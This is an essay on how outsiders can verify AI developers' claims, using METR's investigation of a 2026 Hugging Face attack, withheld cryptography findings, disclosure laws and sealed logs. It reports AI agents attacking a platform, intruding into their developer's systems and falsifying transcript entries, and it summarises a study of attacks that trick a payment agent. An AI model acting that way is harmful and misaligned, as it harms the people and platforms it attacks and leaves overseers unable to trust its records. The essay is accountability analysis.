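Developers often deal with these problems through gated access, which lets chosen people see a model or a record on stated terms. If three evaluators check a developer's claim this way and agree with it, they provide a check that Robinson Crusoe could not provide for himself, because they may notice a mistake that everyone at the company shares. But Popper wanted anybody who had learned the technique to be able to repeat a test. A reader who doubts the three evaluators can't repeat their test and has to trust them instead of the developer.

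Popper's comparison with a jury shows other weaknesses in testing by chosen evaluators. Jurors also examine evidence on everyone's behalf, but the accused doesn't appoint them, choose their question or edit their verdict, and a higher court can reopen the case.

A restricted check can still be a useful start. Soviet astronomers alone controlled the probe that first photographed the far side of the moon, and later probes corrected a mistake the astronomers had made. The value of such a check depends on who saw the evidence, who chose those people and who could prevent publication. Two cases from 2026 differed greatly on these points.

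### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published their findings with an unusually full account of the terms. (Greenblatt works for another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and was on contract to METR.)

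They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and talked to nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They therefore had a long record of what the model did but could not test the model again.

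OpenAI also added one of the seven questions the two sides agreed on, and it set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the agents' use of similar message boards since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants fuller investigations to cover the causes too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

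OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. But the investigators had kept the right to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the text did not disclose, and they stated that it had not. Readers therefore know roughly where material was removed, but not what it said.

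The investigators also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator who depends on invitations has the same incentive to be careful, but few mention it.

A copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, appears on the discussion site LessWrong, where one commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Airlines and manufacturers help the NTSB establish the facts but don't write its conclusions.

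OpenAI responded well to criticism during the investigation. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators objected that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, and they revised the report considerably.

Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found clear errors in its work. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and they did not notice for some time. A critic who suspects further errors can't give the transcripts to a different model, because OpenAI still has them.

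### Weaknesses in unnamed algorithms

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

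Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already vouched for the discovery. He told journalists on 3 December, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about the discoverers to the US National Security Agency. Outsiders don't know whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves or relied on the Americans. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings rattled the markets.

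No number of failed searches can refute the announcement, just as none can refute the claim that unicorns exist. To give critics a claim they could refute, the companies would have to name an algorithm and say how much easier it had become to break.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how outsiders can check such work. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so the discoverer can send people the code to test whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack faster, though a Lean proof of the right statement would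 help.

People can sometimes test a secret method by its results. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia claimed that he could solve certain cubic equations. A rival set him thirty problems, and he solved them all. Anyone could check his answers by putting them back into the equations, although he kept his method secret. Similarly, a critic could create a new cryptographic key, keep the private part, and challenge Anthropic to forge a signature with it. But the test would reveal which algorithm was weak. It would also fail if the weakness reduces the computation an attack needs without making the attack practical.

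The companies have a reasonable case for waiting, because they are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027 and other organisations need time too. They also defended their research by saying that cryptographic "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", which is close to what Popper meant by corroboration, but they have not said when they will publish the attempts that succeeded.

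Widely used cryptographic algorithms are public, so other mathematicians can still find the weaknesses independently, as Coulomb found Cavendish's law. Cryptographers have rediscovered secret work before. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the British centre belongs, devised what we now call the RSA system in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three academics in the United States published the same system in the late 1970s. Outsiders can't do the same for the Hugging Face incident, because nobody can rediscover what OpenAI's agents did in July without OpenAI's model or its logs.

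| | Hugging Face investigation | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who outside the company saw evidence | Three researchers | The US government; it is unclear how much the British agency saw |
| Who chose them | OpenAI | The companies went to the US government, which told the British agency |
| What they could examine | About 1,300 transcripts, 70,000 messages and files, and nine members of staff | Not public |
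| Who could prevent publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the warning that something important was missing | The companies, in close consultation with the US government |
| What other critics can test | The report's reasoning, but not the record behind it | The algorithms, without knowing which ones are weak |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR's investigators depended on OpenAI's staff as well as its management. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

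CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a thorough investigation had found that the dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It also denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

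The three answered in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to the press.

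OpenAI and Korbak could both be telling the truth. He may have given METR information in a way that broke a rule while believing his job required it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because they haven't seen the messages or the findings of OpenAI's investigation. An employer may have legitimate reasons not to publish evidence about its former staff.

In the letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much more limited access, a prediction that outsiders will find easier to test. They also said that current employees had become afraid to speak. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing its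 rules on what staff may share with evaluators.

### What the law makes public

A company can withdraw an invitation at any time, so several governments now require large developers to disclose some things. The rules differ in how much the public gets to see:

| Rules | What the public sees | What only officials or auditors see |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models the company uses internally |
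| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | A safety framework | What an independent auditor examines each year, starting in 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and its Code of Practice | A summary of the training data, and summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce a serious risk | The full safety framework, reports on each model, and technical documentation |

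None of these rules gives the public a right to transcripts. California also lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed, give the reason, and keep the full text for five years. Readers of a redacted document are in much the same position as readers of the METR report.

Publishing a safety framework, which describes how a company intends to manage serious risks, helps critics only if the framework rules something out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But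 a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Many of the commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even about pausing development. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "consider" something "as appropriate". California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The fine may even encourage vagueness, because each company writes the framework it can be fined for violating.

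An official or auditor who sees restricted records is still a chosen evaluator, and the public can't repeat the check. Officials have an advantage over METR because the developer didn't choose them and can't disinvite them. Auditors may be less independent if the developer hires and pays them, as companies do with accountants.

### Contracts and good-faith testers

Outsiders who need no special access to test a product can still be barred from publishing the results. In the early 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt compared several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a term to its licence that barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other software companies copied it.

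A similar term in an AI company's contract could cover transcripts. A tester who signs it might be allowed to report that a model failed 12 of 100 tasks, but not to publish the logs of those 12 failures. Other people would then have the tester's score and a different one from the developer, but no logs to check them against.

Even without such a term, a developer can close a tester's account. In September 2024, OpenAI warned some users that they could lose access for asking the o1 model about its hidden reasoning. The company wanted to protect that reasoning from competitors, but the warning would also deter someone checking whether the reasoning matched the answers. That March, several hundred researchers and others had signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and follow stated rules.

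The law offers testers some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue testers or close their accounts, and the policy may not cover someone who studies whether a model flatters its users. California's law protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but it doesn't protect outside testers. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they give access to, if the evaluators follow certain rules. They also promise not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. This limit is close to the convention among security researchers and much better for critics than a permanent veto.

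Developers could also agree on a standard extract that shows more than a score but less than a full transcript. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, propose a common format in which an agent would supply its visible output, the tools it used and some "evaluator-safe" background. They describe it as an early proposal that still needs testing. Someone would have to decide what is safe to show, and a developer deciding alone could leave out anything embarrassing.

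### How to seal a record

A developer that can't publish its logs today can still make it impossible to change them later without anyone noticing:

1. The developer puts the logs in a file and runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash.
2. It publishes the hash the same day and keeps the file secret.
3. Later it gives the file to a regulator, an evaluator or the public.
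4. Whoever receives the file runs it through the same function and compares the result with the published hash.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file into a 64-character code. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody has publicly shown how to find two files with the same code. If a file's code matches the one the developer published, the file is almost certainly the one the developer had when it published the code.

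Scientists used a cruder version in the seventeenth century. In 1610 Galileo sent out a jumble of letters that recorded a discovery he was not ready to announce. In the right order, they spelled a Latin sentence saying he had seen the highest planet, Saturn, in three parts. (He had seen its rings, but not clearly enough to recognise them.) Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a different sentence, which said Mars had two moons. With SHA-256, nobody should be able to find a second text that matches the published hash.

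The developer has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contains only a score such as 62.0%, an outsider can hash all 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0% and see which one matches.

The developer can also sign the record. It uses a private key to produce a signature, and anyone can check this with a matching public key. A signature shows that the holder of the private key approved the file, so the developer can't easily disown it later. (Hashes and signatures both rely on cryptography, and the companies' statement of 5 December does not say whether it concerns either of them.)

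Until the developer releases the file, critics have no logs to criticise. They cannot learn what the logs contain from the hash alone, just as a reader cannot learn about logarithms from Percival's encrypted book. If the developer loses or deletes the file, no one can use the hash to check the logs.

Sealing a record also can't show that it was accurate, because a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was sealed. Wijk and colleagues estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they read contained entries that the agents had falsified, though the falsifications they found were small and easy to spot. If OpenAI had sealed those transcripts the moment each run ended, every hash would still have matched.

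### One good score out of twenty

Nor does a matching hash show that the developer has opened all its files. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 have exactly eight right, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so

probability of 8 or more = (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

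The developer runs the test 20 times, with the model guessing afresh each time, and seals every run. The probability that at least one run scores 8 or more is

1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 68%.

The developer then opens the best run and doesn't mention the other 19. The hash matches, the transcript is genuine, and the model did score 8 out of 10. A reader who thinks this was the only run will conclude that guessing would rarely do so well, though the score would not impress anyone who knew about all 20. Readers can't detect the omission from the opened file, because everything in it is accurate.

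The simplest remedy is to state how many runs there were. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is a good example. The study replayed 4,371 attempts to trick an AI payment agent, using 14 models, with and without an automatic check on each payment. Uchibeke published the data, a hash of the frozen version, and a plan with two additions made before the analysis. The paper reports that 225,964 of 244,776 planned evaluations (92%) finished, and lists 5,395 errors.

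These counts matter because Uchibeke works for the company behind the check, and the main results favour the check. On three of the five sets of rules, the models made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 evaluations without the check, and none in 69,297 with it. A critic can see where the missing 8% are and ask whether they could have changed this result. Two of the models, for instance, have no results with the check for attacks that took several messages. But a company with dangerous or private data could not release all of it this way.

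If critics know that there were 20 runs of ten questions, they can demand a higher score. A guessing model has a 19% chance of scoring at least 9 in at least one of 20 runs, but only a 2% chance of getting all ten right. But good models would often fail a test that required ten out of ten. A model that answers 90% of such questions correctly gets all ten right in only 35% of runs. A longer test is fairer, but the developer has to pay for writing and running more questions. On 100 questions, a guessing model scores 70 or more about once in 25,000 runs, while the model that is right 90% of the time almost always does.

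Developers can also announce beforehand which run will count. Medical researchers have done this on a large scale by registering their trials. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large US-funded heart trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, reported a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later. They could not be certain that registration caused the drop, but registering a trial makes it much harder to choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

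Registration is less reliable if a model gives nearly the same answers every time. A developer could try 20 versions of the prompt in private, find one that happens to score 8 on these questions, and register a run that will probably score 8 again. An outsider can prevent this by choosing new questions after the developer has fixed the model and the prompt. This requires a steady supply of new questions and an outsider whom both sides accept.

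When the records are too sensitive to publish, an outsider can ask to open a random selection. The developer publishes a numbered list of hashes, one for each run, and the outsider chooses which files to read while the rest stay secret. If 5% of the files contain a problem that a reader would recognise, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The developer can also include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Removing run 7 would then change every later hash, and anyone who had copied the latest published hash would notice.

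None of this reveals a run that the developer left off the list. To find such a run, outsiders need a second record of the same events. The Hugging Face investigators had the agents' messages as a second record alongside the transcripts. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample they concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

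Records of computing time could serve the same purpose for benchmarks, since every benchmark run uses computing time. An auditor could compare the hours used with the runs the developer declared. But training, testing and customer requests may share the same machines, and developers treat their computing records as trade secrets. The auditor would need to search the company's systems directly, which OpenAI did not let METR's investigators do.
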